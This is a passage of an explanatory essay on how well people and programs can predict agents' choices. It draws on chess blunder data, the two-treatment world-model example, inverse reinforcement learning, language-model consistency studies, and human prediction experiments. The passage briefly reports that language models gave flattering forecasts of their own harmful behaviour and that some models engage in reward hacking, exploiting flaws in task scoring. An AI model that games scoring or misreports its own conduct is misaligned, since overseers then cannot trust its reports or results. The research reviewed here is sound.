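Adding ratings and time to the measures of difficulty made no visible difference to the predictions. Rating was still informative on its own, giving 62 percent correct predictions when the researchers compared decisions in exactly the same position. But differences between positions were larger than differences between players. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90 percent of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30 percent were. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

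People did somewhat worse than the computer model. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions, along with the players' ratings and the time remaining, and had to say in which position White had blundered. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the model on the same kind of question. The model had an advantage that few people could match, because its inputs included the number of possible moves that were blunders, taken from the tablebase.

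Blunder potential misses some of what makes a choice difficult. In the race to 15, two of the three options are mistakes at every position in the table above, so each position has a blunder potential of about 67 percent. Yet people made six times as many mistakes at the start as near the end. The chess study also relied heavily on fast games, with three minutes per player in the data on time, so it provides little evidence of what people could work out with hours to think.

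A high blunder potential can make a perfect player easier or harder to predict. If only one move is safe, a person can predict it with certainty using a tablebase, but is likely to pick the wrong move without one. If every move is safe, anyone can play the position correctly, but the moves are equally good, so a person can't tell which one the perfect player will choose.

### Two options and no shortcut

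Suppose an AI can answer a single question only with "yes" or "no", knows the correct answer, and has the goal of giving it. How hard it is to predict the AI's answer then depends entirely on the question.

Some questions look hard but can be answered with a simple rule. For example, an AI might be asked whether 7^1,000,000, which has 845,099 digits, ends in 1. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and a million is divisible by four, so the number ends in 1 and the AI will say "yes". A person can predict this without writing out the number.

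Other questions have no known solution but plenty of evidence. For example, nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the starting position in chess. Most strong players believe that perfect play leads to a draw, so a person could be fairly confident that the AI will say "no", even without a proof that this answer is correct.

Suppose someone multiplies two secret prime numbers, each 300 digits long, and publishes only the result. An AI is then asked whether the 150th digit of the smaller prime is even. Mathematicians have published no quick way to find the primes, and earlier cases offer no pattern to go by. The AI has two options, a known goal and no opponent, but a person who does not know the primes can predict its answer little better than by tossing a coin. Anyone who could reliably predict the AI's answer could also answer the question.

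## What must be known besides the options?

To predict an agent's choice, a person has to know, besides its options, its goal, what it expects each option to lead to, how reliably it picks the best one and how it breaks ties. In tic-tac-toe, the rules supply the goal and the consequences of each move. In most other settings, people have to infer an agent's goal and expectations from its past behaviour. Several combinations may fit that behaviour, which can leave even a choice between two options completely unpredictable.

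### Two treatments

The taxi's screen shows the passenger how long the taxi expects each road to take. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how well people can predict an agent without such a screen. In its setup, an observer watches an agent in one environment and then has to predict what it will do in another. The observer sees the information the agent receives, its actions and how well they turn out, but not its *world model*, the agent's internal picture of what causes what.

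Bellot and colleagues make two assumptions that help the observer. The first is that the agent is competent, or *grounded* in their terms, meaning that it has correct expectations about the results of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it. The second is that the agent is optimal, meaning that it chooses whichever action is best according to its own world model. The observer also knows what the agent values, so the only unknown is what the agent expects in the new environment.

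An agent is *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action because, in every world model that fits the evidence, some other action is better. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one. If the agent has only two options, the two definitions are equivalent, since ruling out one action leaves only the other.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. Patients come in five equally common kinds, but nobody can tell which kind a given patient is. The table also shows whether each kind already has the blood pressure that a second drug would produce.

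| Kind of patient | Already at that blood pressure? | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | fails | works |
| 2 | no | fails | works |
| 3 | no | works | fails |
| 4 | yes | works | works |
| 5 | no | fails | fails |

Treatment 1 works for 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 percent, so the AI gives treatment 1. An observer who has seen the success rates can predict this.

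Now suppose that the AI has to treat patients who all take the second drug as well. Nothing changes for kinds 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at that level. For the other three kinds, the past results don't settle what will happen. Here are two world models that the AI might have, A and B, and what each implies for patients on the drug:

| Kind of patient | A: treatment 0 | A: treatment 1 | B: treatment 0 | B: treatment 1 |
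|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | works | fails | works |
| 2 | fails | fails | works | fails |
| 3 | fails | works | works | fails |
| 4 | works | works | works | works |
| 5 | fails | works | works | fails |
| **Success rate** | **20%** | **80%** | **80%** | **40%** |

An AI with world model A will choose treatment 1, and an AI with world model B will choose treatment 0. Both world models fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though the AI has only two options, its goal is known, and it makes no mistakes about its old patients.

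### When past behaviour is enough

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives an exact test for whether an observer can rule out an action when something in the environment changes in a known way. The test compares the worst case for one action with the best case for another.

In the medical example, 40 percent of patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The observer has no evidence about how the other 60 percent will respond to either treatment once they take the drug, so all of them might recover or none. This gives a range for each success rate:

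- treatment 0: from 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent up to 20 + 60 = 80 percent;
- treatment 1: from 0.4 × 1 = 40 percent up to 40 + 60 = 100 percent.

The observer can't rule out treatment 0, because its best case (80 percent) is above the worst case for treatment 1 (40 percent). The observer can't rule out treatment 1 either.

Suppose instead that a share p of patients already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. The worst case for treatment 1 is p, and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.5p + (1 − p). Treatment 1's worst case is better than treatment 0's best case when p is more than two-thirds. With the same two options, an observer could therefore predict the AI's choice if 70 percent of its past patients had been like the new ones, but not if 60 percent had.

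The range shrinks if the observer has also watched the AI in other environments where it is grounded. But if the observer and the AI know only that something affecting blood pressure will change, not how it will change, the observer can't rule out either treatment, no matter how much past behaviour they have seen.

Real agents may also not fully meet the two assumptions. In the original example, treatment 1 could be at most 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. If the AI's expectations about its old patients can be wrong by up to ten percentage points for any event, this limit rises to about 55 points. If the AI ignores small differences in expected value, the observer needs a clear gap between the two ranges before ruling anything out.

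These limits apply to an observer who sees only the AI's behaviour and its results. That observer also needs to have seen how both treatments turn out, including the one the AI would normally reject. Someone who could read the AI's world model directly could easily predict which treatment it would choose.

### Several goals for the same behaviour

The observer in the medical example knows the AI is trying to cure patients. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI actually pursues another goal, and the observer doesn't know how that goal relates to curing patients, the AI's past behaviour again rules nothing out.

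*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers usually describe the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and assume that the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the possibly infinite set of reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal.

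Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes what an agent does. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. The ambiguity matters for prediction when two goals that fit the behaviour seen so far would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

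They give the example of an agent in a gridworld that always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, slightly less than x and pass through y whenever that doesn't make the trip longer. Both goals fit what the agent does in this maze. If someone moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, an agent that values both might go to y, while one that values only x would still go to x.

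In such cases, an experimenter who can redesign the agent's environment can work out its goal by giving it choices between two options. In Amin and Singh's procedure, the agent first chooses between pairs of squares, as in a knockout tournament. Since the experimenter can test many pairs at once, seven rounds are enough to find the agent's favourite among 100 squares, and another seven to find its least favourite. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining square and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Another seven rounds determine the value of every square to within 1 percent of the range between the worst and the best.

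Amin and Singh thought it unrealistic to expect that much control over an agent's surroundings. They also simulated agents in mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When they inferred the rewards from a single maze, even the best method they tried was typically off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

An agent's rewards can remain unknown even when we know exactly how often it takes each action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In a world with 100 situations and four actions in each, there are 400 rewards to find, and knowing how often the agent takes each action still leaves 100 numbers undetermined. Watching the agent under sufficiently different conditions, such as where its actions have different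 effects, can determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them.

But a person may be able to predict an agent without knowing its whole goal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a 2022 proof that, if the observed environments differ from each other in the right way, the inferred rewards carry over to new environments even when they don't fully identify the goal. It also notes that engineers have had great success using rewards inferred from expert drivers to guide self-driving cars on roads the experts never drove.

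All these results assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. Without this assumption, people cannot in general infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains. In the tic-tac-toe position where O should take an edge, a player who takes a corner may be trying to lose, or may be trying to draw and have made a mistake. If people can assume any mistakes they like, they can reconcile any goal with any behaviour.

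### Do AI systems pick the best option?

Whether today's AI systems behave like optimisers depends partly on the kind of mistakes they make. If a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, anyone who knows that goal can predict what it will do. They can't if the system fails in a different way each time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference in language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times. If a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, its error is *bias*. If it switches between answers, its error is *variance*. They split the total error into these parts:

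error = bias² + variance

They then calculated what share of the error was variance, and called this *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if none is.

The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer almost every time. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, larger models made less coherent errors, though the researchers called this trend noisy.

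The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the models bigger reduced their bias much faster than their variance. The models seemed to learn what the goal was sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

Error-incoherence is a share of a model's mistakes, so a model can score high on it while making very few mistakes. Someone who knows the right answer can predict such a model well. The study's main models date from 2025, so its results don't show how the strongest current models behave.

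### Predicting decisions from beliefs

The evidence is more encouraging for short, single decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how a social science experiment would turn out, with 500 cases of each type. For each case, they answered three questions about how likely something was and 13 that required choosing between two options.

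They then assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. If this belief is z, the chance that the model says "yes" to decision j follows the formula:

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The numbers αⱼ and βⱼ are the same for every case, and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If βⱼ is large, the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" at a certain level of belief, as an optimiser would.

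The researchers inferred a model's belief from some of its answers and used that belief to predict its other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

Some of the questions described the same decision in different words. A prompt might set the threshold for acting at a probability above one-third, describe missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet at two to one. These wordings are equivalent for an agent that only cares about expected value. The weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest models showed little sign of this. For these models, a formula fitted to two of the three subjects and two of the three wordings also predicted decisions in the remaining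 subject and wording.

This supports treating strong models as roughly consistent optimisers when they make one decision at a time. It doesn't solve the problem of the two treatments, because Smolin and Wilder inferred each belief from the model's other answers about the same case. Many of the prompts also told the model what to aim for. The predictor was a statistical model fitted to hundreds of cases, so the results don't measure how well a person would predict.

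The beliefs were not completely stable either. In a further test, the researchers had each of two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability. About half the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had produced. A forecaster who knows what a model concluded in one conversation may therefore be wrong about what it will conclude in the next.

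### Asking the AI what it would do

A person who lacks all this information might ask the AI what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine language models, running three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured how often each model did certain things in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then compared these rates with various forecasts.

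The forecasts were scored by their correlation with the measured rates. A score of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and 0 means they give no useful ordering.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of what it would do, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of what AI agents in general would do, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
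| Other models' accounts of themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seemed to have some knowledge of AI systems in general, but almost none about themselves. They also gave more flattering answers about themselves. When they had only a description to go on, their forecasts of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

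Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, found that a model's stated probability was a good guide to its decisions, perhaps because they asked what the model believed about the patient or the game, while Blandfort and Pawar asked what it would do. Someone trying to predict an AI's choice may do better to ask it about the facts that the choice depends on and then work out the decision.

Watching other AI systems helps predict a model's behaviour only where the systems behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation between situations was specific to one model. The share was about 4 percent for how well models answered questions in different subjects, since mostly the same subjects were hard for all of them. It was about 10 percent for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and about 97 percent for tests of whether agents follow a policy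 while carrying out a task. On one of those policy tests, the other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with the target model's, so it did not help predict what the target model would do.

These percentages depend on which models the researchers compared, and they are upper limits on how much a model could know about itself. The correlations also concern how often a model does something across many trials, which is easier to predict than a single choice.

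### Looking at the agent's plan

Some agents write down their plans in a form that a predictor can use. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared four agents in a version of Sokoban with four boxes and four targets. They trained neural networks to predict each agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Even with four directions to move in, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves.

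Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. Given only the current position and action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40 percent of the time. When it was also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most, this rose to 87 percent. If mistakes were independent from one action to the next, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83 to 97 percent. MuZero makes a new plan at every step, so it doesn't always follow the old one.

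The other two agents, DRC and IMPALA, had no explicit plan to read, though DRC, unlike IMPALA, behaves as if it plans. Access to their internal calculations improved the predictions only moderately. Another way to predict them was to run a copy of the agent in a simulation of the game and see what it did. When the simulation was accurate, this worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker.

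The researchers then made the simulation less accurate, for example by using a smaller neural network or making some of the agent's moves fail at random. This generally hurt predictions of DRC's and IMPALA's actions more than it hurt predictions based on an explicit plan. A plan can still show which actions an agent plans to take when its model of the world is inaccurate, but a copy of the agent in a faulty simulation may encounter unfamiliar situations and behave differently.

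These agents had the same goal and could make the same moves, so the differences came from how they made decisions and which parts of that process the predictor could see. The predictors learned from up to 50,000 of an agent's earlier moves. The researchers did not test whether people could read the plans equally well.

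## How well do people predict AI agents in experiments?

People predict some of an AI agent's choices almost perfectly and others worse than random guessing would, even when the number of options stays the same. In an experiment with four options, at least three-quarters of the participants who saw no explanations predicted some choices correctly, but at most a quarter predicted others correctly. In an experiment with 36 options, between 3 and 93 percent of participants predicted correctly, depending on the choice. People did best when the agent's choice had an obvious reason, such as winning the game immediately.

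### Four quadrants

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict the choices of an AI-controlled tank in a simple war game. (This is Andrew Anderson, not the Anderson who studied chess blunders.) The tank sits in the middle of a map with four quadrants, which can contain forts, towns, cities and other tanks, some friendly and some hostile. It has to attack one of the quadrants. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. After destroying something, it moves to a new map but keeps its current health.

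The participants watched the tank make 14 decisions. Each time, they looked at the map, said which quadrant the tank would attack and why, and then saw what it did. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. Of the participants, 78 percent had played at least ten hours of similar strategy games.

At four decisions, at least 75 percent of people who saw no explanations predicted correctly. At two others, no more than 25 percent of any group did. Both times the tank had several similar enemies to choose from and attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest. At another decision, 77 percent of participants were wrong. Many expected the tank to attack an enemy tank, because the enemy had the least health or threatened a friend, but the tank attacked a fort elsewhere that was worth more points.

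People who know nothing about an agent should predict it about as well as chance. These participants did worse because many of them shared a mistaken idea of what the tank was trying to do. They also didn't improve over the 14 decisions, even though they saw the right answer after each one.

The 25 percent chance level makes the task look harder than it was. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the same data and lists the points the agent expected from each quadrant. At the first decision, it expected to gain 31 points from the best quadrant and lose 28, 284 and 313 from the others. Participants hardly ever picked some of the quadrants. Anyone who can rule out two quadrants and guess between the other two will be right half the time.

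### What explanations changed

Anderson and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped. One group saw only the game. A second also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw *reward bars*, which show the agent's estimate of how many points each option will earn and where those points will come from, and a fourth saw both explanations.

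The researchers could draw the reward bars because the agent estimates six types of points separately, such as those for damaging an enemy fort or destroying a friendly one, and then adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here, s is the situation, a is an attack on one of the quadrants, and each term on the right is the future score the agent expects from one type of point. The agent chooses the attack with the highest total. Participants saw the explanation of each decision only after predicting it, so they couldn't predict the choice by comparing the four totals and had to apply what they had learned to a new map.

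The explanations helped people describe the agent. At the end of the session, participants described how they thought it made decisions, and the researchers scored their answers. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen none. The explanations had no such benefit for predictions, either in the original analysis or when Koujalgi and colleagues gave credit for near misses.

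At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with none made the best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly expected the tank to attack the enemy with the least health. Another, who had seen both explanations, tried to consider the tank's own health, which side each object was on and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong quadrant. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, reports that seeing both explanations placed a disproportionately high mental load on participants. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups together.

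Which explanation helped also depended on the decision. For the decision where the tank attacked a fort instead of an enemy tank, about two-thirds of the people who predicted it correctly had seen reward bars. For another, where the tank attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest enemy, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggested that these people needed the saliency maps to notice how much the agent's own health mattered.

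The reward bars also showed a flaw in the agent's reward estimates. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random to learn, and so sometimes hit its friends. After training, it no longer attacked at random, but its estimates still included the penalties. It therefore predicted a loss of points for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

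### Six actions and a routine

An agent may also follow a fixed routine instead of working out which action best serves a goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied such agents in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, using a gridworld with walls, coloured blocks and six possible actions. They wrote ten programs to control the agents. Some programs followed simple patterns, such as patrolling the grid, while others had a goal, such as finding all the green blocks.

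In one experiment, 25 people recruited online watched a person act out one of the programs for 20 steps and then predicted that person's next five actions. Another experiment used the same set-up but had people predict the programs themselves. Someone guessing at random has a one in six chance of getting each action right and a one in 7,776 chance of getting all five.

The researchers compared people with a method they called ROTE, which uses a language model to write many short programs that might explain the agent's first 20 steps. ROTE gives more weight to programs that fit those steps better, and uses the most likely ones to predict what comes next. It multiplies a program's weight by 1 − ε for each action the program predicts correctly and by ε/5 for each one it gets wrong, where ε allows for some randomness in the agent's behaviour. If ε is 0.1, these factors are 0.9 and 0.02, so each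 mistake makes a program 45 times less likely. A program that fits all 20 steps therefore gets 2,025 times the weight of one that fits only 18, if both started out equally likely.

People and ROTE did not differ significantly in predicting the programs, either on the next action or over several actions, but an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference. When predicting the people who acted out the programs, ROTE did better on some repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but human predictors did much better on a clockwise patrol and on moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

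Jha and colleagues also tested a program that infers an agent's beliefs, goals and desires, then works out its most likely action. The program was significantly worse than ROTE at predicting the scripted agents. This is a problem for the intentional stance when the agent is not an optimiser. An agent that patrols clockwise may have no goal that explains why it doesn't patrol anticlockwise, so an observer has to recognise the pattern.

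### Nine actions and a flowchart

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 participants something closer to the agent's program, a *decision tree*, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that approximates a neural network's choices. The participants answered four questions about the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man by saying which action the tree led to, so they did not have to work out the agent's goal. The agent had nine possible actions, so a random guess would be right 11 percent of the time.

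*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), an earlier version of the study with 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning, shows how such a tree works. One path through its tree has three tests:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173?
2. If so, is feature 4 at most 2,305?
3. If so, is feature 2 at most 6,695? If so, take action 7.

One question in the 2026 study gives these features values of about 6,893, 765 and 6,188. All three pass, so someone using this tree should answer "action 7". The tree printed with the later study starts with feature 13 instead, so it is unclear which tree the 50 participants used.

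This tests whether people can follow a flowchart. The features are numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody has given them a meaning. A participant could therefore answer every question correctly without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

A person who reads the tree correctly may still mispredict the agent, because the tree only approximates the agent's behavior. Qian and colleagues also made decision trees for agents in a moon-landing game with four actions. For one of these agents, the tree's action matched the agent's in 78 percent of situations, so someone who followed the tree perfectly would be wrong in the rest.

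Other agents were so repetitive that nobody would need a tree to predict them. One Ms. Pac-Man agent took action 8 in all 173,506 situations the researchers recorded. An agent in another arcade game, Road Runner, had 18 possible actions and took the same one all 278,159 times. Anyone who had watched either agent for a minute could have predicted its next move more confidently than they could predict which of two equally good squares an agent would choose in tic-tac-toe.

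### Thirty-six squares

Koujalgi and colleagues ran their own experiment with many more options. Their game resembles tic-tac-toe but is played on a board with nine columns and four rows, and a player needs four in a row to win. The 86 participants, none of whom studied computer science, watched an agent play three games and then predicted four of its moves in another. The paper gives the number of options as both 36 and 144, but participants had to name one of 36 squares, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

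The table labels the board's columns with letters and its rows with numbers. The table's last column covers only participants who saw no explanations. It shows how far, on average, their answers were below the agent's own choice in the agent's ranking of the squares.

| Prediction | Agent's square | Exactly right | Average places below the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F2 | 10 of 86 (12%) | 10.6 |
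| 2 | D2 | 3 of 86 (3%) | 4.8 |
| 3 | G2 | 3 of 86 (3%) | 1.8 |
| 4 | E2 | 80 of 86 (93%) | 0.2 |

According to the paper, 89.5 percent of people, which would be 77 people, correctly predicted the agent's fourth move, which won the game. The agent could still have chosen any free square, but people had to consider the other squares only if they doubted that it would take an immediate win.

The wrong answers were often reasonable. For the second prediction, 61.6 percent of participants chose G3, which the agent ranked among its top four squares. For the third, 44.2 percent chose E2, which the agent took one move later to complete a line from D2 to G2 and win. Many participants seem to have worked out where the agent was building its line, but not the order in which it would fill the squares.

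They may even have predicted a better move than the agent made. A player who has D2 and F2 can take E2 to make three in a row, which threatens to win at both ends if C2 and G2 are free. Taking G2 instead leaves a single gap at E2, which the opponent can block.

The agent was not a perfect player. It used a neural network to estimate the chances of winning, losing and drawing from each square, and chose the square with the best estimate. The researchers made a range of agents by introducing random changes and selected the ones that played best. One participant thought blocking the opponent would be a good move but found it hard to "think like" this agent. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since they all received $20 however well they predicted.

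### Giving credit for near misses

When an agent has many options, marking predictions only as right or wrong loses a lot of information, because a person who names the agent's second choice gets the same mark as one who names its worst. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore used the agent's own estimates to measure how wrong each prediction was.

Their *loss in value* compares the agent's estimates for two squares:

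loss in value = V(agent's choice) − V(person's prediction)

V is the estimated chance of winning minus the estimated chance of losing. The *loss in rank* is instead how many places lower the person's square is in the agent's ranking.

The two measures can score the same mistake differently. The agent valued its best and second-best squares at 0.2118 and 0.2009 at the first prediction, and at 0.2438 and 0.2011 at the second. Someone who named the second-best square would be off by one place both times, but the loss in value would be about 0.01 the first time and 0.04 the second. The two squares were nearly tied at the first prediction, so a wrong answer there is weaker evidence that the person misunderstood the agent.

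The researchers also turned ranks into school grades. A prediction among the agent's top four squares earned an A, the next four a B, and so on down to an F for anything below sixteenth. A random guess would earn an A about one time in nine. On the second and third predictions, only 3 percent of participants had named the exact square, but most received high grades. They had greatly narrowed the options without finding the exact move, as Dennett claimed the intentional stance lets people do.

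For groups, the researchers ranked the squares by how many people had chosen each one and compared this ranking with the agent's. Their score runs from 0, if the lists have nothing in common, to 1:

score = pᵏ × o(k)/m + ((1 − p)/p) × Σ pᵈ × o(d)/min(m, d)

The sum runs over every depth d from 1 to k, the length of the agent's list. Here o(d) is the number of squares that appear in the top d places of both lists, m is the number of squares that received at least one vote, and p determines how much the top places matter. The published scores fit p = 0.9. If everybody names the agent's first choice, the group scores 1. If one person instead names the agent's third choice, the lists agree fully at depth 1, half at depth 2 and fully from depth 3 on, so the group scores 0.955.

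This score is less useful when an agent has few options. If all four quadrants in the tank game get at least one vote, a group scores 0.78 even when its ranking is the exact reverse of the agent's. At one of the decisions that no more than a quarter of any group predicted correctly, every group still scored 0.855.

When predictions were scored with partial credit, explanations had only one significant effect in the 36-square game, and it was negative. The researchers divided participants into eight groups, one for each possible combination of three displays of the agent's estimates. On the first prediction, people who saw one particular pair of displays chose squares that averaged 15.4 places below the agent's choice, compared with 10.6 for those who saw no displays. Random guesses would average about 17. The result barely reached significance (p = 0.042), and the researchers ran several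 such tests, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Does having more options make agents harder to predict?

Comparing the tank game with the 36-square game cannot show how the number of options affects prediction, because almost everything else differed too. The agents had different goals and chose their actions in different ways. Participants made 14 predictions on changing maps in the tank game, but in the 36-square game they watched three whole games and then made four predictions. The explanations also differed.

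In both experiments, prediction accuracy also varied widely between choices with the same number of options. People predicted the winning move in the 36-square game better than the tank's hardest decision, even though the tank had fewer options. But they predicted the tank's easiest decision better than the agent's third move in the 36-square game. Comparing one decision from each experiment could therefore suggest that more options make an agent either easier or harder to predict.

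None of the experiments described here varied only the number of options. A researcher could do this by forbidding some of an agent's moves in a single position, but the difficulty of the prediction would depend on which moves remained. In the 36-square game's second prediction, a choice between D2, which the agent took, and a square it ranked near the bottom would probably be easy to predict. A choice between D2 and G3 would be hard, since most people already expected G3. Because these choices differ in difficulty even though both have two options, the researcher would also have to control how close the agent's estimates were and how obvious the reasons for each move looked.

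### The goals people see in an agent

Many wrong predictions in the tank game came from people misjudging the agent's priorities. People readily attribute priorities to AI agents they watch. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people, five with some background in reinforcement learning and four with none, as they watched an agent learn to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. The participants talked about what the agent wanted, what it knew, how it decided and how it learned.

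Participants attributed some goals to the agent that it did not have, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. Someone who believed this might expect the agent to take a long way around a hole when a shorter route would earn just as much. Participants also described the agent as thinking over its moves or following a system, which may overstate how deliberately it planned.

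The researchers then showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room without breaking the furniture and the other pushing medicine across a table. This time, they explained the robots' objectives and rewards first. The 816 written answers fell under the same four themes. The study shows what people assume when they watch an agent, but the researchers did not ask them to predict its next action, so the study doesn't measure how often those assumptions lead to wrong predictions.

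In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people saw three frames from a game of Pac-Man, either as screenshots or as saliency maps, and predicted which of the possible directions Pac-Man would take. They also circled what they thought had influenced the decision. Among those who saw saliency maps, 60 percent expected Pac-Man to keep going down towards the pellets.

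### Predicting language models

Language models rarely have a fixed list of moves, but people can still predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such predictions in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024). Participants learned whether a model or a person had answered one question correctly, then judged whether the same model or person would answer another correctly. The researchers collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 subjects and tasks.

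People generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not always perform as they expected. A language model may solve a hard problem but fail an easier one of the same kind, which people rarely do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to trust them with, because their successes on some questions led people to expect too much on others. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may make surprising mistakes on other kinds of questions.

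Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives an observer more information, but Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, found that reading the reasoning is not the best way to predict what a model will do. They considered whether a model that has just answered a prompt would give the same answer again, and which parts of the prompt one could remove without changing the answer.

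To measure how often the model would repeat an answer, the researchers ran it ten times on each prompt. If it answered "true" eight times and "false" twice, the right forecast after seeing a "true" answer is 7/9, or 78 percent, because seven of the other nine runs agree. After seeing a "false" answer, it is 1/9, or 11 percent. To test how much each part of the prompt affected the answer, they removed one part at a time, ran the model ten more times and measured how much less often it gave its original answer.

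Levy and colleagues then trained copies of the model to forecast these numbers from a single piece of its reasoning. The copies did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did with the same text, and were estimated to use less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The tests covered mathematical word problems, factual claims and logic puzzles.

No people made forecasts in this study. The researchers expected human readers to have the same difficulty as the two large models, because both would take the reasoning at face value, and the reasoning often leaves out things that affected the answer. If the model's answers vary at random from run to run, even a reader who understood the reasoning perfectly could not always predict the next answer.

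## How can one tell that the option set is really small?

To tell whether an agent's option set is really small, one has to examine the agent and its surroundings, because the rules list only what it may do, not everything it can do. If a tic-tac-toe board has six free squares, the rules allow the next player six moves. A child playing on paper could also mark two squares in one turn or tear up the paper. A program may really have only the six options if all it can do is name a square to a referee program that rejects illegal moves.

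Even a complete list of actions may leave out some of their effects. A program that names square 5 also uses electricity and takes a certain time to answer. A prediction can fail because the agent can take an action that isn't on the list, or because an action on the list does something the predictor didn't know about.

### Twelve ways to win at chess

Yudkowsky argues that almost all real-world domains are rich, or may be for all anyone knows, because most things in the real world affect many others. For example, he lists twelve ways to win a physical game of chess.

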